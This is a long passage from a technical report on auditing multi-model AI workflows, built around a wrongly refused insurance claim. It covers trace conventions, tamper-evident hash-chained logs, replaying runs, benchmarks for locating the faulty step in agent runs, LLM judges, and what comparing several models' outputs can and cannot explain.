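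The OpenTelemetry names are still changing. Their status is "Development", which the monitoring vendor OpenObserve ranks below "Release Candidate" and "Stable". The database vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from v1.37 to v1.41. One release renamed the provider field, and later ones added spans for retrieving documents and running whole workflows. A search that uses only the old provider field will miss newer records. OpenTelemetry also tells the makers of older recording software not to switch to the new names by default, so two parts of the same workflow may use different names.

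The project has since moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post for the vendor TrueFoundry. Companies are adopting the format anyway. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched a public beta in October for exporting traces in this format. But OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that fitting the conventions to each new framework still takes substantial engineering time. It also describes a trial in which agents do much of this work and engineers review it.

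For Hallam, the default settings matter more than the names. As OpenObserve notes, debugging a bad response usually requires the actual prompt and answer, but standard conventions avoid capturing such sensitive data by default. An insurer could therefore follow the conventions and record a tree of spans for her claim that doesn't contain the date.

### Detecting later changes

Even a complete record is of little use to Hallam if the insurer can quietly edit it after she complains. A hash function helps to detect this. It turns a text of any length into a short string, always gives the same string for the same text, and makes it impractical to find a different text with the same string. In a chained log, each hash also covers the one before it:

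$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\Vert$ joins two texts. If someone deletes C's remark about the invoice from entry 2, the entry no longer matches the stored $h_2$. If they also replace $h_2$, then $h_3$ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute all the hashes that follow, so the insurer has to regularly deposit the latest hash with a third party, such as a timestamping service. Changes made before the deposit will still go unnoticed.

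A chain also cannot prove that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. If the insurer's code cut C's remark before logging the assessment, the chain will preserve the shortened version. The chain cannot reveal a run that the workflow never logged, or confirm that the model named in an entry is the one that ran. A digital signature adds evidence of whose key signed the entry, but that key usually belongs to the company under review.

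Raza and colleagues include hashes, signatures and timestamps in their version of the Minimal Explanation Packet. They also propose a gate that releases a decision only if the signatures and hashes are valid and some other checks pass. Otherwise, it alerts a person and rolls the decision back. They have not tested this in a deployed system. Wang and colleagues surveyed a selected set of 71 works and found no mention of tamper evidence or signing in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed. Existing tools therefore seem to offer little of this protection, though systems outside the survey may have it.

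### Running it again

Replaying a run can show whether a particular output affected the result, which the log alone cannot show. To replay Hallam's run from step 1, the engineer loads the file as it was before the policy lookup and reruns the remaining steps. The engineer must first disable or simulate any step that acts on the outside world, or every rerun will send Hallam another refusal letter.

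An engineer can replay a run by reusing the models' stored outputs or by calling the models again. Reusing the outputs tests the code between the models, such as the date parser, and should give the same result every time. Calling the models again shows how they respond when the engineer changes one stored output.

This needs several reruns of the altered version and about as many of the original, because the result might have changed without the alteration. If the insurer refuses in 10 of 10 reruns with 5 April and 0 of 10 with 4 May, chance is not a plausible explanation. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Suppose the engineer rewrites the consolidator's instructions, and C's remark survives in 3 of 10 reruns instead of 1 of 10. If the new instructions made no difference, four survivals in twenty reruns would still split 3 to 1 or more unevenly 58% of the time. Even when all ten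 reruns give the same result, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of that result extends down to about 69%.

The engineer could also add a line to the intake instructions saying that the form puts the day first. If the model then wrote 4 May every time, the insurer would have a fix but still wouldn't know why the model misread the date originally.

Reruns differ for several reasons, including random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token, does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on the number of requests. If two tokens have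 almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

Providers also update and retire hosted models. Once the version that processed Hallam's form is gone, a replay tests its successor instead. The insurer can avoid this for model C by keeping a copy of the weights, but it can't do that for model A.

Outside data may also change after a run. Hallam may have cancelled her policy since the refusal, so a live lookup could give a different answer. Replaying the stored tool results usually solves this, but it fails for the most important test in her case, which is rerunning the workflow with the corrected date. The original run looked up the policy in force on 5 April. The rerun has to look up the policy in force on 4 May, and the trace has no stored result for that date. The engineer needs a copy of the policy database as it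 stood on the day of the claim.

### What the records cost

Storage grows faster than the number of steps if every call includes all the earlier text. In a run of 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, the inputs total about 5 million tokens, or roughly 20 megabytes of English text. Storing each piece once and referring to it by its hash reduces this to 100,000 tokens. Scanned documents and database copies take up more space, but storage is probably not the main expense for a workflow like Hallam's.

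Engineers' time may cost more. Hu and colleagues discuss the objection that full provenance favours companies with plenty of resources and slows useful products. They reply that lack of trust is holding back adoption more than record-keeping does, citing business surveys and research on self-driving cars. That may be right for large companies, but they don't estimate what the records would cost a small one.

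Personal data is the harder problem. A full trace contains Hallam's address, her policy and whatever else she wrote on the form, and a health insurer's traces would include medical histories. Raza and colleagues suggest giving each kind of reader a different view of the same trace. This limits who sees the data, but the company still has to store it. Masking personal details before storage is safer for the customer but can destroy the evidence. A filter that replaced every date with "[DATE]" would have removed the cause of Hallam's refusal from the record.

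The GDPR also limits how long a company may keep personal data, while the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping the logs of high-risk systems. If an insurer chains hashes of the texts instead of the texts themselves, it can delete a text without breaking the chain in its log. A plain hash of a short field gives little protection, because anyone can hash all 365 dates in a year and look for a match. The insurer should therefore add a random value before hashing and delete that value along with the text. Once they are deleted, the run cannot be replayed. If Hallam complains after that, the insurer may be able to prove that nobody has tampered with its log but unable to tell her which date it used.

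## How is a long trace turned into an explanation, and does it find the faulty step?

A complete trace is usually too long for anyone to read. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected traces of agents answering research questions. They averaged about 287,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels, and the longest was 7.5 million. Ruth Hallam's run has only five steps, but an employee with a hundred complaints to answer would still want a short account of it that points to the right step.

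The obvious way to explain a long trace is to give all of it to a language model and ask for an explanation. Vineis and colleagues compared this with a more laborious method, published in September 2026, in which a model does many small tasks and ordinary code checks the results. They aim to show users what an agent did and don't assess whether its answer was right. Finding the step that caused a failure is a separate problem, studied in other experiments.

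### From a trace to eight labels

The method first converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps. Software labels each item as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response, so that later stages can handle traces from any kind of agent.

A model then splits the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to check separately. For Hallam's claim, these might include finding the date of loss, checking whether the policy was in force on that date, and calculating the payout.

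After each step, the model answers whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled and whether the trace contains evidence that settles it. Evidence is internal if the agent produced it, in a reflection or a tool call's arguments, and external if the environment returned it. For every yes, the model must cite an item in the trace. Code discards any citation to an item that doesn't exist or is the wrong kind, and an optional check tests whether the cited text settles the requirement.

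For requirement $r$ at step $t$, let $\beta_t(r)$ be 1 if the agent acts as if the requirement is settled and 0 if it does not. Let $\epsilon^{\text{int}}_t(r)$ and $\epsilon^{\text{ext}}_t(r)$ record in the same way whether there is internal and external evidence. A fixed rule turns the three values into a label:

$$\gamma_t(r) = f\big(\beta_t(r),\ \epsilon^{\text{int}}_t(r),\ \epsilon^{\text{ext}}_t(r)\big)$$

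Three yes-or-no values give $2^3 = 8$ combinations. The table shows what would produce each one for the requirement about Hallam's policy, which the workflow can settle with either a yes or a no.

| Label | Acts as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully grounded | Yes | Yes | Yes | The lookup returns the policy's status, an assessor repeats it, and the workflow decides the claim |
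| Self grounded | Yes | Yes | No | An assessor writes that cover had not begun, and the workflow decides without a lookup |
| Externally grounded | Yes | No | Yes | The lookup returns the status, and the workflow decides without any model commenting on it |
| Genuine gap | No | No | No | The trace contains nothing about cover yet, and the next action is the lookup |
| Ungrounded | Yes | No | No | The lookup fails, no model mentions cover, and the workflow decides anyway |
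| Missed internal evidence | No | Yes | No | An assessor has written that cover had not begun, and the workflow asks Hallam whether she was insured |
| Missed external evidence | No | No | Yes | The lookup has returned the status, and the workflow runs it again |
| Missed recognition | No | Yes | Yes | The lookup has returned the status, an assessor has repeated it, and the workflow still asks Hallam |

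In the first four rows, the agent's behaviour fits the evidence. Vineis and colleagues count the last four as mismatches.

Suppose the method treats all the models in Hallam's workflow as one agent. After step 0, the requirement about her policy is a genuine gap, because nothing in the trace settles it and the workflow is about to look the policy up. After step 1, it is externally grounded. The lookup has returned "No policy in force on 5 April 2026", and the code sends the file on for assessment. Once the assessors write that the loss came before the cover, the requirement is fully grounded, which is the best label available. It keeps that label until the refusal letter goes out, even though the refusal is wrong.

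The fault is in a different requirement, establishing the date of loss. The form's "04/05/2026" could mean 5 April or 4 May, and the format check returned only "valid date". The only support for 5 April is the intake model's own output, so the requirement is self grounded, and the report contains no mismatch there either. If the model that checks the evidence also reads dates month first, it might accept the form as support for 5 April.

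Counting self-grounded claims as a good fit makes sense for a method that only describes whether an agent acted on the information it had. It is a weakness for a reviewer, because an agent can produce a false statement and then act on it without any mismatch. A simple remedy is for an auditor to check every important fact labeled "self grounded", using the citations to find where to look.

Finally, a model turns the labelled report into a narrative, with a short explanation of each step and an overall summary. It is instructed to use only what is in the report. The method still depends on a model to split up the goal and find the evidence, so the checks in code catch bad citations more reliably than misread evidence. *TraceSIR* (2026), which describes another system for turning traces into reports, lists dependence on the underlying models among its limitations.

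### How closely the reports match a person's

Vineis and colleagues ran their method on 548 traces of agents answering questions, most of them with tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of the traces, a person read the original and filled in the same kind of report by hand. A generated report's score is the share of requirements, counted again at every step, that it gets entirely right:

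$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t \text{requirements matched at step } t}{\sum_t \text{requirements in the human report at step } t}$$

The method's reports scored 0.816 on average. When Vineis and colleagues prompted the same model to fill in the whole report at once, the average was 0.061 and 74% of the reports scored zero.

A requirement with the right label but the wrong citation gets no credit, and a model that fills in a long form in one go will make many such mistakes, so the low score doesn't mean that the model misunderstood 94% of what happened. The human reports also follow Vineis and colleagues' own scheme of requirements, evidence and labels, so the score measures how well the method fills in a form designed for it. A report on Hallam's run could score a perfect 1.0 and still describe the refusal as fully grounded. Because only one person annotated each trace, there is also no figure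 for agreement between two people to compare with 0.816.

The method did worst, at 0.644, on the eight traces from *TRAIL*. Those traces mostly contain the agent's own reasoning and no explicit calls to external tools. The comparison is weak with only eight traces, but it fits the expectation that a less detailed trace leads to a poorer explanation.

People also rated the narratives and were satisfied overall with 97% of those from the full method. Direct prompting did much worse, and in 99 of the 548 cases it produced no narrative after 20 attempts. Some of those traces were too long for the free Gemini plan that Vineis and colleagues used, so a company with a paid plan might see fewer failures.

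### Can another model do the checking?

Having people check every explanation would defeat much of the purpose of generating them automatically, so Vineis and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge would give the same ratings as people. On 23 narratives from direct prompting, the judge rated 83% satisfactory overall, while human raters rated 22% satisfactory. Of the 18 narratives that people rejected, the judge rejected only 3. It also rated all 23 as complete enough, while people rated 7 as not complete enough.

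Vineis and colleagues suggest that the judge may give more weight to fluency and apparent completeness. If so, it has the same weakness as a human reader who accepts a plausible explanation without checking it against the trace.

The judge was better at spotting unfaithful narratives when it could compare them with the method's structured report. Across all the approaches, it caught 14 of the 16 narratives that people considered unfaithful to the trace. But it became too strict. The published percentages imply that it also rejected about 20 of the 70 narratives that people had accepted. An insurer could use this stricter judge if an employee read everything it rejected, but could not safely let the more lenient judge, which worked without the report, approve letters.

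A lenient judge can still be useful for comparing methods. In the larger set of traces, the judge preferred the full method to direct prompting, as people did in the smaller sample, but by less than half the margin. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that three different judges ranked models in much the same order when grading their explanations of failures. This agreement supports using judges to rank models, but it is little evidence that a particular explanation is good enough to send to Hallam, because three judges could all be too generous and still agree on the ranking.

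### What failed runs have in common

Chaduvula and colleagues collected 50 runs in which an agent handled airline customers' requests, such as changing a booking. An LLM judge, GPT-5, read each trace and marked whether the agent had made any of six kinds of mistake. The judge had no information about which runs had succeeded.

State-tracking errors stood out. An agent makes one when it fails to keep a consistent picture of the task as it changes, for example by losing track of which flight it has already cancelled. The judge flagged these errors in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones.

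The published figures do not fit together. Chaduvula and colleagues' table of results lists 22 failures and 28 successes. But the exact rates are 0.526 and 0.194, and no whole number of runs out of 22 or 28 gives those. They fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, and the rates for the other five kinds of mistake fit the same totals. The paper doesn't explain the difference. These are the counts that the rates imply:

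| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| State-tracking error flagged | 10 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 25 |

Fisher's exact test gives a 2.7% chance of a split at least this unlikely if the 16 flags were spread among the 50 runs at random, regardless of success. That would be fairly good evidence if Chaduvula and colleagues had singled out state tracking in advance, but they examined six kinds of mistake and drew attention to the one with the largest gap. Multiplying by six to allow for this gives about 16%. State tracking may well matter, but someone should repeat the test on more runs.

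Chaduvula and colleagues' other experiment provides weaker evidence. An agent attempted 33 web tasks and succeeded at 2. The judge flagged a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. They interpret this as a sign that such mistakes are decisive, but if the 15 flags had been assigned at random among the 33 runs, there would still be a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

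Even a solid association would not show that state-tracking errors cause failures. The paper's abstract states that these errors reduce the probability of success by 49%, based on comparing a success rate of 6 in 16 with one of 25 in 34. This reads like a causal claim, despite the paper's own caution about correlation. Difficult requests could lead to both more state-tracking errors and more failures. Longer runs also give the agent more chances to be flagged. The judge was not told how each run ended, but it read the whole trace, so it may sometimes have recognised a failure and looked harder for mistakes.

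The judge flagged incorrect tool calls more often in the airline agents' successful runs (45%) than in their failed ones (32%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were small and recoverable, and that some came from agents attempting more complicated work.

The same mistake is possible in Hallam's workflow. Suppose the insurer found that assessors remark on odd invoice dates much more often in claims it has wrongly refused. The remarks would be a good warning sign, and sending every claim with such a remark to a person would catch many mistakes. But a misread date causes both the remark and the refusal, so deleting the remarks would not prevent the wrong refusals.

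### Finding the faulty step in one run

An engineer looking at one failed run needs to know which step was faulty, and a pattern across fifty runs doesn't identify it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find that step. The paper calls it the decisive error and defines it as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success, which is nearly the same target as in *FALAT*.

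Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. They read the logs and sometimes visited the web pages an agent had visited, but their procedure, as described, did not involve rerunning anything. The labels are therefore the experts' careful opinions about what a corrected run would have done, even though the definition is causal.

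Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to read the whole log at once, to read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or to repeatedly choose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The abstract reports that the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%, but those figures come from different methods. GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, and best at naming the step when it read one step at a time. Random guessing would have found the right step about 11.6% of the time, averaged the same way, so 14.2% is a poor result.

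Naming the faulty agent is easier than naming the faulty step, partly because an agent usually acts more than once. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. In Hallam's workflow, each model acts once, so naming the faulty model would also identify the faulty step.

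Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. In the shorter logs, step-by-step reading found the faulty step 25.5% of the time when the model was given the right answer to the original task, and 15.3% when it wasn't. An insurer rarely has that answer at the start of a complaint. Without it, a model reading Hallam's trace might not flag the step where "04/05/2026" becomes 5 April, because the conversion looks normal. If the model was told that the insurer should have paid, it would have a reason to recheck the date.

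Later models have done somewhat better. *DeFA* (2026) reports that step-by-step prompting with three models found the exact faulty step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When failures, and came within three steps of it about 60% of the time. The models were also more useful for analyzing many failures together than for diagnosing single ones. In a system of several agents, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. An insurer could use such a method to decide which component to improve first, without relying on it to diagnose any single claim.

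### Finding every error

*TRAIL* sets the harder task of finding every error in a trace and saying what kind it is. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces from agents that answered questions or fixed software. Each trace took them 30 to 40 minutes.

Deshpande and colleagues tested eight models in 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the question-answering traces and 5% on the software traces for identifying both the location and the kind of error. For location alone, it scored 54.6% and 23.8%. The software traces were too long for three of the models to process. These scores are old, and newer models that accept longer inputs may do considerably better.

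A reviewer could score perfectly on *TRAIL* and the engineer would still not know why a run failed. The traces contain nearly six errors each on average, and about 42% of the errors are formatting mistakes or failures to follow instructions, many with little effect. A reviewer who found every error would leave the engineer with a list to work through. In Hallam's run, that list might include the misread date, the consolidator's omission of C's remark, and a missing field in model B's assessment that made no difference.

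### Planted faults are easier to find

Some methods score far higher. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) builds a graph of each run that links consecutive actions by the same agent, messages sent and received, and data produced and used. It then searches backwards from the visible error to collect every earlier step that could have led to it. A formula ranks those steps, giving 70% of the weight to a step's position in the run and most of the rest to its links to other steps. Without using a language model, the method ranked the faulty step first in 94.9% of 550 test cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the full trace.

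All 550 cases are synthetic. Wang generated runs of 8 to 15 actions and planted one fault in each, with 60% of the faults in step 2 or 3. Position features alone were enough to find 87.3% of the faults, so the high score may depend heavily on where Wang put them. Wang replies that early decisions affect everything after them, and the method also found 92.7% of the faults planted at step 7 or later.

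The published formula also makes it hard to see how position alone could do so well. The position score is an average of four numbers. Two of them, a step's position and one minus that position, always add up to one. In a run without branches, the other two (distance from the error and depth in the graph) also add up to a constant, so every step gets the same position score. Wang's graphs do have some branches, though, and the code may differ from the formula.

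Real faults do not reliably come early either. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to be near the start. But in the 486 failed customer service and software engineering runs that *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes, critical errors often came in the middle or later. A ranking tuned to one collection could therefore mislead an engineer working on another. It would also have little information to use in Hallam's run, because every step leads to the letter and the backward search rules nothing out.

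The clearest evidence on planted faults comes from a method whose developers tested it on both planted and natural faults. In *RecordRoute* (2026), Duan, Li and colleagues trained a simple program to rank the steps of a failed run by the words and word fragments they contain. Its scores are among the highest published in 2026. It picked the exact faulty step in 90.9% of 6,257 planted failures from the Who&When Pro collection, but in 27.1% of 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026).

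*ReCast* (2026) explains how the developers of Who&When Pro created failed runs. They inserted an error into successful runs and kept only the cases in which the outcome changed to failure. This gives much better labels than reading the traces does, because the inserted error is known to have caused the failure. But an inserted error may also look different from the text around it. A program that only compares words cannot follow an argument or check a date, so its success suggests that many of the inserted errors can be detected from wording alone. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, also located 62% of the inserted errors without training on the collection.

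Other differences account for part of the gap. Runs average about 6 steps in Who&When Pro and about 27 in TraceElephant, where a random guess is therefore much less likely to be right. Duan and colleagues also had far fewer natural failures to train on. Their method scored 27.1%, well ahead of the 18.8% and 11.0% scored by the two trained methods they compared it with. But an engineer who relied on it would still start with the wrong step in nearly three out of four failures.

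### From a suspect to a cause

A method that is often wrong can still be useful to an engineer if it produces a shortlist of steps and something else confirms the cause. The methods above only produce candidates, and agreement between careful readers does not confirm the cause either. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three people annotated every run, and at least two agreed on a label in 98.2% of the customer-service runs and 91.9% of the software runs. This agreement makes the labels more dependable, but two people can share a mistaken idea of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

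Confirming that a step caused the failure requires an experiment, such as replaying the run with that step corrected. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes how to do this at scale. In failed runs, a model proposes corrections to find the step whose correction makes the run succeed. In successful runs, software inserts a fault and checks whether the run now fails. These two methods produced more than 2,000 runs with a known decisive error, which the developers used to train a fault-finding model.

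The shortlist keeps the number of replays for one complaint manageable. If a method usually comes within three steps of the fault, the engineer has seven steps to test, the step it names and three on either side. Ten reruns for each, plus ten of the original, make 80 reruns, which is practical for a short claims workflow but slow for an agent that spends hours on a piece of software. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* develops a more principled shortlist, a set of steps chosen to contain the decisive error at a rate the engineer sets in advance.

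Each test also needs a correct action to replace the suspect one. To get one, *AgenTracer* gives its analysing model the right answer to the original task. For step 0 of Hallam's run, the correction is a single date, which she can supply. For a bad plan at the start of a 120-step software task, the engineer would have to write a better plan. If the rerun then succeeded, it could be because the new plan was unusually good.

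## What does comparing several models' outputs explain?

A replay usually keeps the models the same and changes what one of them receives. A reviewer can instead give the same input to different models. If three models process the same file and one produces a different conclusion, the conclusion depended partly on the choice of model, and the reviewer can examine that disagreement more closely.

Bandara and colleagues built their December 2025 architecture around comparing several models' outputs. They object to the common practice of asking the model that made a decision to justify it, and argue that a workflow with only one model has no independent output to compare with that model's answer.

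### From one prompt to one answer

The workflow's code creates a single prompt and attaches the material for the task, such as a photograph of a patient's teeth. It sends the same prompt and material to every model in the group. The models run in parallel and none receives another's output, so one model's mistake can't affect the others. The code then stores every output word for word.

The consolidator starts only after all the models have finished. In the general design, it receives the original task followed by all the outputs. Its instructions are to compare the outputs, look for conflicts and unsupported claims, remove repetition and irrelevant material, and write a single result. When outputs conflict, only the consolidator has the authority to decide what to do, and it can resolve the conflict, lower its stated confidence or mark the point as uncertain.

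Bandara and colleagues treat explainability and responsibility separately. The stored outputs serve as the explanation, because a reader can see where the models differed. The consolidator handles responsibility by enforcing safety rules and policies. Nobody has to write an explanation, which suits an engineer or auditor who has time to compare outputs, but Hallam would still need someone to compare them for her.

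They applied the design to five tasks: writing news podcasts, interpreting recordings of a muscle reflex, grading gum inflammation from photographs, diagnosing psychiatric disorders from conversations, and classifying radio signals on 5G networks. They report that it reduced invented statements and gave more robust diagnoses than single models did. However, they publish no error rates for the design or the single models. They also say they assessed reproducibility, but report no repeated runs.

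The evidence is one printed example for each task. *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes about 2,000 annotated conversations, with a sixth set aside for testing, but its results are similarly limited to sample diagnoses and graphs of the training process. The examples are still worth reading closely because they include the models' original outputs, so a reader can check the consolidator's output against them.

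### Three models grade the same teeth

In the dental example, three models graded gum inflammation from one photograph. Their instructions gave a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Dentists number teeth with two digits. The first is the quarter of the mouth (1 and 2 are in the upper jaw, 3 and 4 in the lower), and the second counts outwards from the middle, so tooth 13 is an upper canine. A dash means the expert or model did not mention the tooth.

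| Tooth | Expert | Pixtral | Qwen2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | – | – | – | 3 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 31 | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| 32 | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| 33 | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| 41 | 3 | – | – | 2 |
| 42 | 3 | – | – | 2 |
| 43 | 3 | – | – | 3 |

All three models matched the expert on teeth 11, 12, 21 and 23. For tooth 22, the majority matched the expert. For tooth 13, Qwen2 and Llama chose level 2, while Pixtral agreed with the expert on level 1. The consolidator grouped tooth 13 with 12 and 23, and wrote that most predictions put these teeth at level 2, with slight variation between 1 and 2. A dentist couldn't tell from this summary that the models disagreed only about tooth 13 in that group, but could see it in the stored outputs.

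Llama was also the only model to report severe inflammation at tooth 14. The consolidator labeled this finding unconfirmed and possibly an overestimate, which seems right, since the expert did not list tooth 14 either.

The same caution worked badly for the lower jaw, which only Llama reported. Llama found all six inflamed teeth that the expert marked there. It gave four of them the expert's grade and graded teeth 41 and 42 one level too low. All four teeth that the expert graded as severely inflamed are in the lower jaw. The consolidator labelled Llama's lower-jaw findings less reliable and based its overall diagnosis of mild-to-moderate gingivitis on the upper jaw. But it recommended that a clinician review the lower jaw or take more images before confirming a diagnosis. A clinician who followed this advice would probably find the inflammation.

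Pixtral and Qwen2 wrote nothing about the lower jaw, although the printed instructions require a section on each jaw and provide a grade for healthy gums. The consolidator's output cited disagreement between the models as the reason for its doubts, but an omission doesn't show that a model judged the lower jaw healthy. Ordinary code could have detected the missing sections and called the two models again, to give the consolidator three assessments of the lower jaw to compare.

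Llama also listed tooth 13, an upper tooth, among its findings for the lower jaw, and the consolidator copied this without comment. Comparing three models and having a fourth review the results did not catch the mistake, but a simple rule about the first digit of the tooth number would have.

### A consolidator that misquotes a model

The radio example shows more clearly why a workflow should keep the original outputs. Three models examined an image of a radio signal and had to name its class or label it "Unknown". Pixtral output "SSVT unknow", Qwen output the same text followed by an end marker, and Llama output "unknown" followed by an end marker.

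The consolidator wrote that Qwen had answered just "SSVT" and was confident. It then counted two models in favour of SSVT, one of them unsure, tentatively labelled the signal SSVT, and called for further analysis. It also expanded SSVT as "Sudden Signal Variation Transient". That phrase is not in any of the three outputs or in the printed instructions, which forbid using outside knowledge. A few sentences later, the consolidator suggested checking whether SSVT was a standard term.

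All three outputs contain some form of "unknown", but someone who read only the consolidator's account would think that one model had confidently identified the signal. Bandara and colleagues write that signals labeled unknown by several models receive a high-confidence anomaly label, but this one did not. They print no expert label for this signal, so SSVT could still be correct. Even if it is, the description of Qwen's output is wrong, and a reviewer who knows nothing about radio could find the error in a minute.

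The mismatch may also have arisen because the outputs in the table are not exactly what the consolidator received. The consolidator described end markers after Pixtral's answer, but the printed version has none. A trace with the consolidator's full input would show whether it misread Qwen's answer or received different text from the code.

The architecture adds a consolidator, whose account of the other models needs checking. In Hallam's run, for example, the consolidator dropped C's remark. The three assessors can be compared with one another, but there is only one consolidator, and its output is final. Adding more consolidators would allow a comparison between them, but another step would then have to combine their answers.

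### What the instructions allow

The prompts largely determine what a comparison can reveal. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) also includes parts of the podcast workflow's code, so that workflow has the most complete published instructions. Three models write scripts from the same news articles. The consolidator's instructions list only the topic and the three drafts as inputs and tell it to stay grounded in the drafts, so it can't check claims against the articles. If all three drafts contained the same mistake, the consolidator would have no basis for removing it. In the general design, by contrast, the consolidator also receives the original input.

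Readers can compare the printed scripts, which are about an immigration operation in Charlotte, North Carolina, line by line. The final script mentions social media videos of green-uniformed agents making arrests, which appear only in the OpenAI model's draft, although Bandara and colleagues write that the consolidator kept only information that was consistently supported across the drafts. The consolidator dropped a point found only in the Llama draft, that immigration advocates were warning of racial profiling and human rights violations. Its instructions allow it to keep a fact from a single draft if the fact fits the topic and doesn't conflict with the other drafts, so it could have kept both. Neither paper prints the articles, so a reader can't tell whether the dropped point was accurate.

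In the published code, the consolidator uses the same OpenAI model that wrote one of the drafts. It may have favoured that draft because the writing resembled its own or because the draft was more detailed, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

The code also makes the comparison harder to interpret. The agent named "Anthropic" runs a Llama model, so a reviewer who relied on agent names would credit its draft to the wrong company. The Gemini model runs at a temperature of 0.1 and the other two at 1. At a temperature of 1, a model can write a noticeably different script each time, so some of the differences between the drafts are probably due to chance. An engineer could estimate how much by running each model several times on the same articles. If racial profiling appeared in 3 of 10 Llama drafts and 2 of 10 OpenAI drafts, there would be little reason to treat the point as specific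 to Llama.

In the psychiatric workflow, the prompt prevents the models from expressing most of their doubts. It requires them to give only a disorder's name and code, and forbids them to express uncertainty unless no diagnosis applies. In the printed example, a patient reports flashbacks from an accident and avoids driving and loud noises. Llama-3 and Mistral diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), as the expert did, and Qwen-2 answered "Unknown". A careful reader might ask how long ago the accident happened, because acute stress disorder has similar symptoms but occurs within a month of the trauma. The required format left the models no room to raise this question. The consolidator did raise acute stress disorder, and the conversation contained no dates that could rule it out, but the consolidator chose PTSD, citing the majority among its reasons.

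Other details weaken this example. *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses* uses the same conversation to illustrate the format of its training data, so two of the models may have been right because they had already seen the answer. The consolidator prompt printed in that paper has no place for the conversation, yet the consolidator discusses it in detail, so the real prompt must have been different. Bandara and colleagues reprint the example in a table that names OpenAI's o3 as the consolidator, but the caption names gpt-oss, so an auditor would need a trace to establish which model made the diagnosis.

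The dental prompt has a more basic problem for measuring accuracy, because it allows the consolidator to receive an expert's annotation along with the models' predictions. A hospital might reasonably want this in practice, but in a test it would give the consolidator the answer. The consolidator in the printed example probably did not have the annotation, which would have left little doubt about the lower jaw. Any future accuracy figures for this design should come from runs without the annotation.

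### Would another model have said this?

Comparing outputs is a good way to find out whether another model would have given the same output for the same input. If several different models produce the same strange result, the engineer should look first at what they have in common, such as the input and instructions. If only one model produces it, the cause is more likely to be that model or chance. The three recommendations in Hallam's run matched, so the engineer would start with the claim record. Agreement does not establish that an answer is right, because models can make the same mistakes.

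Disagreement can also reveal an ambiguous input. Suppose the insurer had sent Hallam's form to three intake models, and two had recorded 4 May while the third recorded 5 April. The code could then have prompted her to confirm the date. The insurer instead compared models one step too late, after a single model had turned the date into 5 April. An insurer can't afford to run every step three times, so it should probably compare models only at steps where a model interprets something that later steps don't check.

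Comparing models' outputs doesn't explain why a particular model produced its output. Qwen2 graded tooth 13 as moderate and Pixtral graded it as mild. The models differ in training data, architecture and many other ways, so the outputs don't show which difference led to the different grades. They also don't show whether Qwen2 responded to the colour of the gum or to a shadow in the photograph. To investigate that, an engineer would have to keep Qwen2 and change the photograph, for example by brightening the area around the tooth.

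Agreement has the same limit, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. If Pixtral gave a good reason for grading tooth 12 as moderate, Qwen2's matching grade would not show that Qwen2 had used that reason.

The psychiatric example shows how easily comparing outputs can lead to an unsupported explanation of a model's answer. The consolidator's output suggested that Qwen-2 had answered "Unknown" because it might be more cautious or need more symptoms. The consolidator had no evidence about Qwen-2 beyond that one-word answer, which a formatting fault or gaps in the training data would explain equally well. If a reviewer copied the suggestion into a report, it would look like a finding.

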